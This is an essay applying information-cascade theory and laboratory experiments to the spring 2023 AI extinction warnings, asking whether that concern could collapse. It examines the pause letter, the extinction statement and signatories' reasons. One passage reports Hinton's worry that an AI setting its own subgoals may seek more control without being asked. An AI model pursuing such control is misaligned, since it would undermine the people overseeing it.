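# Could the Rise in Concern About AI Catastrophe Since 2023 Reverse?

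## Why agreement built on imitation can collapse

Concern about AI catastrophe is the worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction or comparable harm, either because people lose control of it or because someone uses it as a weapon. A fairly small community of researchers and philosophers discussed the possibility for years before it reached a wide audience. In spring 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, and governments soon took up the subject.

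Opinions that form this fast sometimes dissolve just as fast. Whether this one could depends a good deal on how it formed. If hundreds of experts examined the evidence separately and reached the same view, it would take a lot of contrary evidence to move them. If a few respected people spoke first and most of the others followed, the agreement is much weaker than the number of names suggests. Economists call this kind of following an *information cascade*, in which people follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence, so that later choices add no information. In theory, cascades have high *fragility*, meaning that the agreement tends to break when a small amount of contrary information becomes public.

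"Concern" covers several things that can rise or fall separately. A *risk estimate* is the probability a person gives, usually in a survey, that AI will cause extinction or another defined catastrophe. *Stated concern* is what people say publicly about that risk in letters, interviews and speeches. *Policy salience* is how much attention governments and legislatures give the subject, whatever anyone believes about it. *Policy* is what they enact, veto or repeal.

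Risk estimates, stated concern and policy salience can easily change independently. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent for a decade and mention it in public once. An executive can stop talking about extinction because customers dislike the topic. The 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, was a policy decision, and the new official language at the February 2025 Paris summit was a change in policy salience. Neither by itself shows that anyone's risk estimate had fallen. Cascade theory is about how individuals form beliefs and make choices, so it applies directly to risk estimates and stated concern. It applies to governments only indirectly, because politicians watch one another too but also have to consider voters, budgets and foreign rivals.

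### The cascade model

Economists arrived at this idea twice in 1992. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* illustrated it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners arrive one at a time. They all know that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better restaurant, and each also has a private tip, which may be wrong. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes into A. The second diner infers what that tip was. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

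Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* and emphasized how easily such a run breaks. A simple numerical example shows the mechanism.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to sign a statement that some technology is dangerous. Before anyone looks into it, the technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each person investigates privately and forms one impression, which is right two times in three. Each can see who signed or declined earlier, but not what those people found. Everyone wants only to be right, and a person whose evidence is exactly balanced follows their own impression.

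The chance of an impression of danger is two in three if the technology is dangerous and one in three if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, each impression of danger doubles the odds that the technology is dangerous, and each impression of safety halves them.

Ruth investigates first, gets an impression of danger, and signs. Anyone watching can work out what she found, so the public odds go to 2 to 1. These are the odds for an onlooker who has seen the choices but has no impression of their own. Sam also gets an impression of danger and signs. If he had gotten the opposite impression, it would have balanced Ruth's, and he would have followed his own and declined. Onlookers can therefore tell from his signature what he found, and the public odds go to 4 to 1.

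Tara is next. If her own impression is of danger, she puts the odds of danger at 8 to 1 and signs. If her impression is of safety, she puts them at 2 to 1 and still signs. Since she signs in either case, nobody learns anything from her signature, and the public odds stay at 4 to 1. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so even when the statement has more than a hundred names, an onlooker who understands the process should still put the chance of danger at 80 percent, the same as after two names. One in five such runs leads to the wrong answer, and onlookers can't tell those runs from the others.

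The rule for what people do when their evidence is balanced matters a little. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) uses the same rule as the example, with an urn that holds two balls of one colour and one of the other. Bikhchandani and his co-authors instead have a person whose evidence is balanced toss a coin. Sam's signature is then weaker evidence, because he might have found nothing alarming and tossed heads. The public odds stop at 5 to 2, and two runs in seven are wrong. A run starts early under either rule. Under the example's rule, more than 98 percent of groups have started one by the tenth person.

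Imitation can start even earlier when the first person to speak is slightly better informed. Suppose Ruth's impressions are right three times in four. Her signature alone puts the public odds of danger at 3 to 1. Even if Sam's own impression is of safety, the odds of danger are still 3 to 2, so Sam signs. Every signature then rests on Ruth's judgement alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people in her position fashion leaders, and think it plausible that the best-informed tend to act first, since they gain least by waiting to see what others do. When an agreement begins with a few eminent scientists, it is sensible for others to follow them, but a long list of names may then rest on very little evidence.

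### What a little contrary news does

Suppose someone now publishes a finding that points to safety and is right two times in three, which makes it as reliable as one person's private impression. The public odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. The next person who gets an impression of safety then faces even odds, goes by that impression and declines to sign, while the next person who gets an impression of danger still signs. People are acting on their own evidence again, so onlookers can learn from their choices. The hundred signatures after Sam's did not make the agreement any harder to overturn. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that public news has to offset only the last informative choice before the cascade began, "even if millions subsequently imitated". With their coin toss, news weaker than a single private impression is enough.

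Even in the pure theory, however, a small contrary finding that breaks a run usually does not reverse it. At public odds of 2 to 1, the next person signs with probability 5/9, which restores the odds to 4 to 1 and restarts the old run. Across all possible sequences, there is a 7 in 9 chance that signing resumes and a 2 in 9 chance that people settle into declining. The contrary finding leads to a lasting reversal 8 times in 15 if the technology is safe and the original run was a mistake, but only 1 time in 15 if the technology is dangerous.

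Each person in the example chooses only once, so Ruth, Sam and Tara play no further part after they sign. In the model, contrary news changes whether newcomers keep joining. It would also moderately shift the private beliefs of people who have already signed. Someone who signed with an impression of danger goes from 89 percent to 80, and someone who signed despite an impression of safety goes from 67 percent to 50. A survey would detect these shifts long before anyone asked to have their name removed.

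Suppose a hundred people each write down an impression before seeing anyone else's, and sixty write "dangerous" while forty write "safe". The forty "safe" impressions cancel forty of the "dangerous" ones, and each of the remaining twenty doubles the odds of danger, which gives 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. One contrary finding cuts that to about half a million to one, so nobody has reason to change their mind. A divided group can therefore hold far more evidence than a unanimous one built on imitation, and the absence of dissent is a poor measure of how solid an agreement is.

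The million-to-one figure holds only if the hundred impressions are independent. If all hundred people had watched the same demonstration and based their reports on it, those reports together would provide little more evidence than the demonstration alone.

When people conform because deviants are penalized, or because a choice works only if others make it too (driving on the left, say), each additional conformist makes the pattern harder to break. In a cascade, the hundredth follower adds no such stability. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a farming village in New Mexico as a possible real case of a cascade that reversed. None of its 84 growers planted a new hybrid corn in 1945, but 60 percent did by 1947 because it yielded three times as much. Two years later the figure was 3 percent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The reversal was striking, but it took more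 than slight news to cause it. People who grow corn to eat have good reason to care about its taste, and they could judge that for themselves.

Herding in this model also requires choices that conceal people's evidence. Banerjee shows that the herd disappears if each person announces a best guess on a continuous scale, because later people can then infer the evidence behind each guess. A stated probability reveals much more of a person's evidence than signing an open letter, a yes-or-no act that conceals nearly all of it. Someone who says 5 percent after hearing ten colleagues say 20 has revealed that their own evidence suggests a lower risk. Stated concern is therefore more prone to cascades than risk estimates, at least where people give their estimates separately and honestly.

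*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this literature, compares people who see only their predecessors' actions with people who also see their predecessors' evidence. Those who see the evidence end up agreeing too, and almost surely on the right answer. Agreement alone is therefore no proof of a cascade. The debate about AI risk falls between these two cases. Researchers publish arguments that anyone can read, but the evidence behind a signatory's private sense of where the technology is heading is much harder to inspect.

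Banerjee also considers rewards for originality, such as those in academia. When people are rewarded more for being first to the right answer than for being right later, they rely on their own evidence for longer, though a large enough crowd still wins them over. Peres and colleagues add participants who ignore everyone else and report only their own draw from the urn, without anyone knowing who they are. These people let the group escape wrong cascades as long as they keep appearing, even if they become rarer as the group grows. For an urn with two balls of one colour and one of the other, the schedule that minimises errors in the long run has roughly the first 35 people acting on their own draw, then one in ten by the 350th person and one in a hundred by the 3,500th. If the independent participants stop appearing altogether, a wrong cascade can last for ever. A pure cascade is thus unlikely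 in a field with even a modest number of habitual contrarians, and AI research has always had plenty.

### Three explanations of a sudden agreement

A cascade is only one reason why many people might start saying the same thing within a few months.

They might have reacted separately to *shared evidence*, a single observation that all of them could make. The obvious candidate in 2023 is the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Anyone could try the language model, and a researcher who had expected such abilities to take another twenty years had reason to revise other expectations too. Views can move together in this way without anyone copying anyone else. The agreement is still less independent than it looks, for the reason given above about the single demonstration, and if people discovered that the observation had misled them, they would all change their views at once. But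 they would weigh news that merely points the other way against something they had seen for themselves.

The agreement might instead be *withheld opinion* coming into the open, where people held a view all along but did not state it until it was safe to do so. The economist Timur Kuran has a related term, *preference falsification*, for when people publicly profess the opposite of what they want or believe because they fear the consequences of being honest. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

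Suppose ten researchers all privately think the risk from AI is serious but have different thresholds for saying so. One will speak regardless, two will speak only once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine others. Only the first researcher speaks. But if one of the pair who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, that person speaks too. There are now two speakers, so the other member of the pair speaks, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion of the risk has changed.

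It can unravel in the same way. If the researcher who spoke first stops, perhaps after joining a company that discourages such talk, then the one who needed nine companions has eight and stops too, the one who needed eight now has seven, and so on until nobody is speaking. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that conformity backed by penalties is usually rigid, but they concede in a footnote that in Kuran's work it can be sensitive to small shifts for some parameter values. The ten researchers were such a case. Unlike a cascade, they respond to changes in the penalty for speaking but hardly to evidence about AI.

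The explanations make different predictions, most clearly about risk estimates.

| Explanation | Did risk estimates rise? | Effect of weak contrary news | Recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Yes, once the first people had spoken, but no further as others joined | People go back to their own evidence, and newcomers stop joining automatically | Uncertain: a new run can form on either side |
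| Shared evidence | Yes, from the date of the observation, including among people who saw no statement | A small shift, in proportion to the news | Little to recover from; views follow later evidence |
| Withheld opinion | No; only stated concern rose | Almost none on estimates; speech falls if speaking becomes costly | Speech returns when the cost falls |

The most useful evidence is therefore risk estimates that the same people gave before and after the spring of 2023. Two surveys of different people can show a rise just because more worried people answered the later one. If the same researchers gave the same answers both times but talked about the danger far more after that spring, the best explanation is that they had previously kept their views to themselves.

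Telling a cascade from shared evidence is harder. Estimates rise under both, and GPT-4 and the first big open letter of 2023 came out within weeks of each other, so the date of a rise does not settle much. The way estimates respond to later contrary news is a better guide. If they fall and then recover, that is weaker evidence against a cascade, because a cascade can break and re-form on the same side by chance, as it does 7 times in 9 in the worked example. A failure to fall is stronger evidence because, according to the theory, a cascade should not stay steady through repeated contrary news.

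Real shifts in opinion probably combine persuasion, greater safety in speaking out, and imitation. GPT-4 may have persuaded a few prominent people, whose statements made it safe for colleagues who already agreed to speak. The number of people speaking may then have impressed others who had no strong view. The first two groups would hold their views more firmly than the third, so contrary news would change the third group's minds first.

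### Cascades in the laboratory

The argument that concern about AI could collapse on slight contrary news assumes that the agreement was a cascade and that cascades among real people are fragile. People tend to take the second assumption for granted. Experimenters have tested it with urns and coloured or lettered balls, and their results support the theory less than its fame would suggest.

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Fragility of information cascades* (2010). At a laboratory in Strasbourg, 96 undergraduates guessed in sequence which of two urns a computer had chosen. In each session, nine participants drew balls that indicated the correct urn two times in three, and everyone could see their guesses. Seven others saw those guesses too, but drew balls that indicated the correct urn four times in five. The experimenters kept these seven people's guesses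 private, so every public guess came from someone with a weaker draw. A correct guess earned 10 French francs and a wrong one cost 5.

In theory, a draw that is right four times in five outweighs any cascade built on draws that are right two times in three. The better-informed participants should therefore have guessed against every run that contradicted their own ball. They had 107 chances to do this and took about a third of them. They broke at least half of the runs when one urn led by three guesses or fewer, but 15 percent when they had seen five or more identical guesses.

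In half of the sessions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also paid participants to report how likely they thought each urn was, and these reports explain the stubbornness. In the theory, an onlooker's confidence stops rising once a cascade begins, but these participants grew more confident with every further guess, almost as though each guesser had reported their own ball. This is like treating the hundred signatures after Sam's in the earlier example as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

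That was partly a mistake, but giving the crowd some weight also helped, because participants with weaker draws did not follow it as reliably as the theory assumes. When a run of guesses contradicted their own ball, they joined it 69 percent of the time and otherwise went by what they had drawn, so later guesses carried some information. The better-informed participants guessed right 78 percent of the time, slightly above the 76 percent they would have achieved with the theory's strategy.

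Their contrary information was private, whereas the theory's claim about fragility concerns public news. An earlier experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt comes closer to testing the effect of public news. After the fourth guess, they drew one or two extra balls from the urn in full view. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues counted 13 occasions on which participants faced a run that several draws contradicted, and the run collapsed on 5 of them. The sample is very small, but the result points the same way.

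Cascades proved less stable in longer sequences. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) calls laboratory cascades "ephemeral". In its experiments, students in California guessed in sequences of 20 or 40 people, where most earlier experiments had stopped at about six, and the reliability of the draws varied. The working version of the paper reports that cascades formed in all 322 sequences, and that at least one broke before the end in 297 of them. The typical cascade lasted about two further guesses when draws were right five times in nine, and nearly eight when draws were right two times in three and 40 people were in line. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84 percent had drawn a ball that contradicted it.

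The "self-correcting" in the title is true only in a limited sense. When a cascade on the wrong urn broke, the next one usually formed on the same urn, and only 11 to 31 percent switched to the right one, depending on the treatment. Correct cascades switched to the wrong urn far less often, 1 to 9 percent of the time. As a result, 63 percent of reversals were corrections, and the guesses improved slowly over a long sequence. Reversals also favor the right urn in the worked example, but there a wrong cascade reverses 8 times in 15 once somebody has cast doubt on it. The students returned to the old answer much more often than in the example, which fits the Strasbourg finding that people treat a long run as evidence in itself.

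One paper therefore concludes that cascades are not fragile and the other that they hardly last. They disagree less than it seems, because the two teams measured different things. The Strasbourg team measured whether one particular person with good contrary evidence would break a run, while the Californian team measured whether anybody would break it over a long sequence. Even if only 1 person in 20 departs from an established run, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will do so over 36 further guesses. Half of the Californian treatments also used much weaker draws, so people had little reason to trust the runs that formed.

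Where the experiments overlap, they agree that a run of identical guesses becomes less likely to collapse as it gets longer. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues note that in the Californian sequences with two-in-three draws, the chance of collapse was below 10 percent after a dozen identical guesses. Both teams also found that people who depart from the expected choice usually do so because of what they drew, so others can learn from the departure. Such departures can also matter outside the laboratory. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a minority who resist social influence and choose what is best can give others a reason to deviate too, until the better option takes the lead.

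These results weaken the inference that a cascade is about to collapse, and they weaken it more as the cascade grows. If people in 2023 behaved like the participants in these experiments, contrary news had its best chance of changing minds in the first days, when few people had signed. Once hundreds had signed, onlookers would have treated the number of signatures as evidence, partly with good reason, and a slight piece of contrary news would have had little effect. An agreement's durability is therefore weaker evidence that people judged independently than the pure theory implies. Some of the rise in risk estimates might also have been a reaction to the length of the list, and would have continued as the list grew, contrary to what the table shows for a strict cascade.

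The students in the urn experiment knew exactly how reliable every draw was, and they learned the answer at the end of each round. Nobody knows how reliable an AI researcher's judgement about extinction is, and there has been no outcome to check it against. People who follow others' views on this question could easily give the crowd too much credit or too little.

The outside world has much more fresh public information. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate its effect on a line of a thousand people whose private impressions are right three times in four. With no public news, the line ends in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. An average of one public finding somewhere along the line raises that to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent. The calculation assumes that the findings are independent and as good as a private impression, which is generous for most news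 about AI. But news about AI has come steadily since the spring of 2023, some of it alarming and some reassuring, and every item has given people a chance to consult their own evidence. The longer the concern lasts under those conditions, the less of it can depend on the first few signatures.

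## Spring 2023: who spoke, in what order and why

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the eleven weeks after GPT-4, two public appeals and one famous scientist's departure from Google brought concern about AI catastrophe to a mass audience. The order in which people spoke helps to show whether they were following one another, but the reasons they gave matter more, because a person can speak after a colleague and still have reached their own judgement.

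### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The first appeal, dated 22 March, was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The pause letter, as it became known, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It asked whether people should accept a flood of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace them, and the loss of control of civilization, but it did not use the word "extinction".

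The letter became news on 29 March with more than 1,100 signatures, including Elon Musk's, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. A copy the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May lists 27,565 signatures, and its website now lists 31,810, so nearly nine in ten came in about the first six weeks. A few early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Institute then began to verify names, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

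On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate the industry. On 30 May all three executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were also among the more than 350 signatories (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

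Governments joined the warnings in the autumn. On 26 October, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said humanity could "lose control of AI completely", according to Improve the News. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. Policymakers were clearly paying more attention to the issue, though the official language changed at the Paris summit in February 2025.

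The organizers of both appeals collected their first signatures in private. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed people who signed the pause letter and report in *Why They're Worried* that the Institute had hundreds of experts' names before it published anything. Roose describes how the Center for AI Safety first showed its sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and how from there it reached the big AI labs. In the cascade model, people choose in turn and each sees every earlier choice, whereas these first signatories knew only what the organizers told them about the others. The list was already long when the public first saw it. If readers treat the length of a list as evidence, as the participants in the urn experiments did, publishing it this way has the greatest possible effect on them.

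### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

When Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked what had changed, Hinton said he had been shocked that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better than anything he could build. He now suspected that digital intelligence was better, because thousands of copies of a model can immediately share what any of them learns, while people have to teach one another slowly. In a talk two days after the news of his departure, covered in MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he added that a system that can set its own subgoals may seek more control without being asked to, because control helps with nearly any goal.

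Hinton also shortened his estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. He told the *New York Times*, in a passage quoted in Axios' *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes*, that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. He told Lazarus it was maybe 20 years away, maybe five. Lazarus pressed him for the probability that AI would wipe out billions of people. Hinton was reluctant to give one, then said 50 percent was the right answer for anyone who faces two possibilities and understands very little about them. Because an estimate made that way mostly reflects ignorance, good evidence in either direction should change it a lot.

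Hinton said that he had "suddenly switched" his views, according to Fortune (2023), and told Lazarus that he had previously ignored the existential threat, so he had not been hiding a settled opinion. But he had been holding back to some degree. He said that everyone who works for an organization censors themselves, and gave this as one reason for leaving Google, along with his age and a wish to praise the company more credibly from outside. Even so, he had told CBS News in March, while still at Google, that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He hardly mentioned other people's opinions among his reasons, although he talked regularly with Ilya Sutskever, a former student who was then OpenAI's chief scientist, and described him as "quite concerned".

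Bengio, a professor in Montreal, wrote about his change of mind while he was still changing it. In April 2023, his *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* explained why he had signed the pause letter. He wrote that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. His main fears were political manipulation and the concentration of power. He thought it important to study systems that might escape their designers' intentions, but he distanced himself from much of others' writing on existential risk because dangers become more uncertain the further off they are.

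Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he first searched ChatGPT for failures and took a month or two to be impressed. (TIME describes a "visceral" reaction on first contact, which makes his change of mind sound quicker than his own account does.) GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. As far as he could tell, the design had not fundamentally changed, and the gains had probably come from more computing power and more or better data. He had expected human-level AI in decades to centuries, but by August he expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He began reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

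Bengio had known the main argument for years. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the reasoning but carried on as before because the danger seemed so remote. He took the argument to heart only after seeing the new models and concluding that the danger was close. This is what we would expect if shared evidence changed his mind, and it suggests that a long stall in AI progress would probably reassure him more than any number of prominent people saying they are not worried.

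Bengio did learn from others. He credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May with the argument that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically exceed it, because computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. Bengio could check this argument himself, so adopting it was different from copying Hinton's conclusion. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) relies more on other people's judgment. The first reason it lists is that "many experts agree" that superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years. Those experts may not have reached their views independently, since many had been looking at the same chatbots and some presumably knew what Bengio thought.

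Accounts like these are limited as evidence against a cascade because people seldom notice that they are imitating someone. Bengio himself warns that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking. The theory would also expect Hinton and Bengio in particular to rely on their own evidence, so their independence does not show that the hundreds who signed after them were independent too.

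### Signing a letter one disagrees with

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, are the best source on those less famous people. They sent 143 messages to the first hundred signatories of the pause letter with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of those who replied had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe.

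Some signatories barely agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but that the main signatories' names could give the letter public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Others wanted to alert regulators, or to give companies a justification for being cautious.

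Andrew Barto's reasons were closer to the letter's. Barto helped found reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and he worried that such a system might pursue a different objective from the one its designers wanted. He traced this decades-old idea to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and had included it in the last section of his own textbook. In 2023 he was bothered that companies were trying out poorly understood systems on the public, which no civil engineer would do with a new kind of bridge. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few whose main worry was extinction. He thought even a 1 percent chance of it was reason enough not to build such systems.

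The signatories shared an unease about the speed of development and a belief that AI needed some regulation. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who did not sign, also noticed how varied they were. He had many friends and colleagues on the list, and remarked in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of them probably agreed with each other "about little else".

The sample is small, and the people in it chose to reply. Struckman and Kupiec also spoke to most of them in late April and early May, after weeks of public ridicule had given signatories a reason to disown the letter's more dramatic lines. But people are unlikely to disown almost every line of a text just to save face, and their reasons were too varied to look like a shared excuse. (The two students put the number of signatures above 50,000, far more than the Institute's own count, perhaps because they included unverified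 names.)

Baeza-Yates did respond to the names above his. For him, they made signing more useful, because a letter with famous names gets attention. The cascade model assumes instead that earlier signatures persuade a person that the danger is real. Attention gives people a reason to join a growing list whatever they think of the risk, but that reason disappears when the press loses interest.

Vardi had never believed in imminent doom, so contrary news could not make him stop believing in it. Such news could more easily change the minds of readers who took the list for a thousand forecasts of catastrophe, because their belief rested on a misreading that any journalist could correct by calling the people on the list.

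### The one-sentence statement

The statement of 30 May was far more specific about extinction than the pause letter, but much vaguer about everything else. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, told Roose that he had kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign. It drew signatures from people who had disagreed about the pause. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reports that Bill Gates opposed the pause in April, but he signed the statement in May. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had argued in *TIME* that the pause letter did not go nearly far enough. He told Fast Company that the sentence sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to those who expect AI to kill everyone by default.

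Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, also signed. Two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and should have paid attention to the word "extinction". People whose risk estimates run from about zero to near certainty therefore signed the same one-sentence statement.

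In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If several hundred names come out on the same morning, nobody has to go first, and people who didn't want to speak alone can speak together.

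All this is consistent with experts having kept their concerns out of public view, and Hendrycks came close to saying so. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He had collected the names, so he was in a position to know, but as the campaign's organizer he also had an interest in people believing that silent agreement was widespread. His description fits the most prominent signatories poorly, since Russell had published a book about the danger four years earlier and Altman had spoken to the Senate about it two weeks before. The statement's preamble also refers to a "growing number" of experts, which implies that some had only recently become concerned.

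The statement went from Hinton and a few other eminent people to the staff of the labs. If those employees already agreed with Hinton, his name made it safer to say so, but if they had no firm view, it may have persuaded them, as a well-informed first mover does in a cascade. The list of signatures would look the same in either case, so the order in which the statement reached people does not settle which happened.

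### The objections of the time

The executives' signatures attracted the most suspicion. In March, the technology columnist Brian Merchant had argued that apocalyptic talk about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy" if you are Sam Altman. The Los Angeles Times repeated the line in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). In the same article, the writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the signatures were linked to the executives' calls for regulation, because social media companies had once asked for rules and then helped to write them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Martyn Thomas of Gresham College was also wary of "anti-competitive special pleading", but he called it prudent to regard superintelligent machines as a threat to human existence.

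The marketing objection is a good reason to give Altman's signature little weight. It doesn't apply to Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, or to Barto, who had retired. Nor does it explain why none of Meta's leaders signed, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes, even though Meta was building the same kind of technology. The pause letter had few signatures from the leading labs, although Musk, who signed it, was reportedly backing a rival chatbot. Discounting the interested parties would still leave plenty of names across the two lists.

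Other critics thought the warnings drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, answered on 31 March. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their objection that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". Two months later Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by the Science Media Centre, called the extinction warnings a "distraction technique" that diverted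 attention from the decisions of the companies building AI.

Hendrycks replied that the industry and governments could and should deal with both kinds of harm, and Bengio had said much the same in April. The interviews with signatories partly support Hendrycks and Bengio, since many signatories were concerned about misinformation, lost jobs and exploited workers. But the critics were mainly claiming that extinction drew policymakers' attention away from other subjects, which could be true even if the risk is real and nobody overestimated it.

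Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained more sharply that the statement gave no indication of how AI might kill eight billion people. Altman, asked twice in the Senate for his worst fear, had said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Hendrycks had deliberately left out the details to get a long list of signatories, so readers had no explanation to examine. Hinton's argument about subgoals and Bengio's about malicious use do describe how a disaster could happen, but neither man could point to a case in which it had. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, thought there was no evidence of an existential threat.

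The most prominent dissenters were LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had helped launch the Google Brain research team. In April they argued against the pause in an online discussion (VentureBeat). After the May statement, Ng wrote that he was "struggling to see" how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, though he accepted that it could cause bias and job losses and concentrate power (Observer-Reporter). LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). By November Ng was accusing big technology companies of exaggerating the danger (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023).

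LeCun could try the same chatbots as his two fellow prizewinners, but he came to the opposite conclusion. Experts could therefore understand GPT-4 and still disagree about the danger, and any explanation of the spring of 2023 based on shared evidence has to allow for that. His dissent is also hard for the cascade explanation to account for. Slight contrary news should interrupt a cascade, yet several hundred people signed the May statement seven weeks after two leading experts had spoken at length against the concern. This is a weak test, though, because LeCun's colleagues mostly knew his opinion already and had a reason to discount it in Meta's commercial interests.

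### How many opinions is a list worth?

Suppose that each signatory has privately estimated the risk, that everyone's estimate is equally noisy, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. Write σ² for the variance of one person's error. The average of n such estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

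The average of m fully independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they sample people in clusters, such as pupils from the same school. For 300 signatories and r = 0.3, the divisor is 90.7, so the list counts as about 3 independent opinions. With r = 0.05, it counts as about 19.

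| Signatories | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 75.2 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| 30,000 | 99.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 |

The list's value never exceeds 1/r, however long it grows. At r = 0.3, the first ten names supply most of that maximum, and the pause letter's growth from hundreds of signatures to tens of thousands added practically nothing. Combining the two lists also adds little, because they overlap. Bengio, Russell and Barto signed both, as did Phillip Isola of MIT, whose name is on a longer list from the Center for AI Safety.

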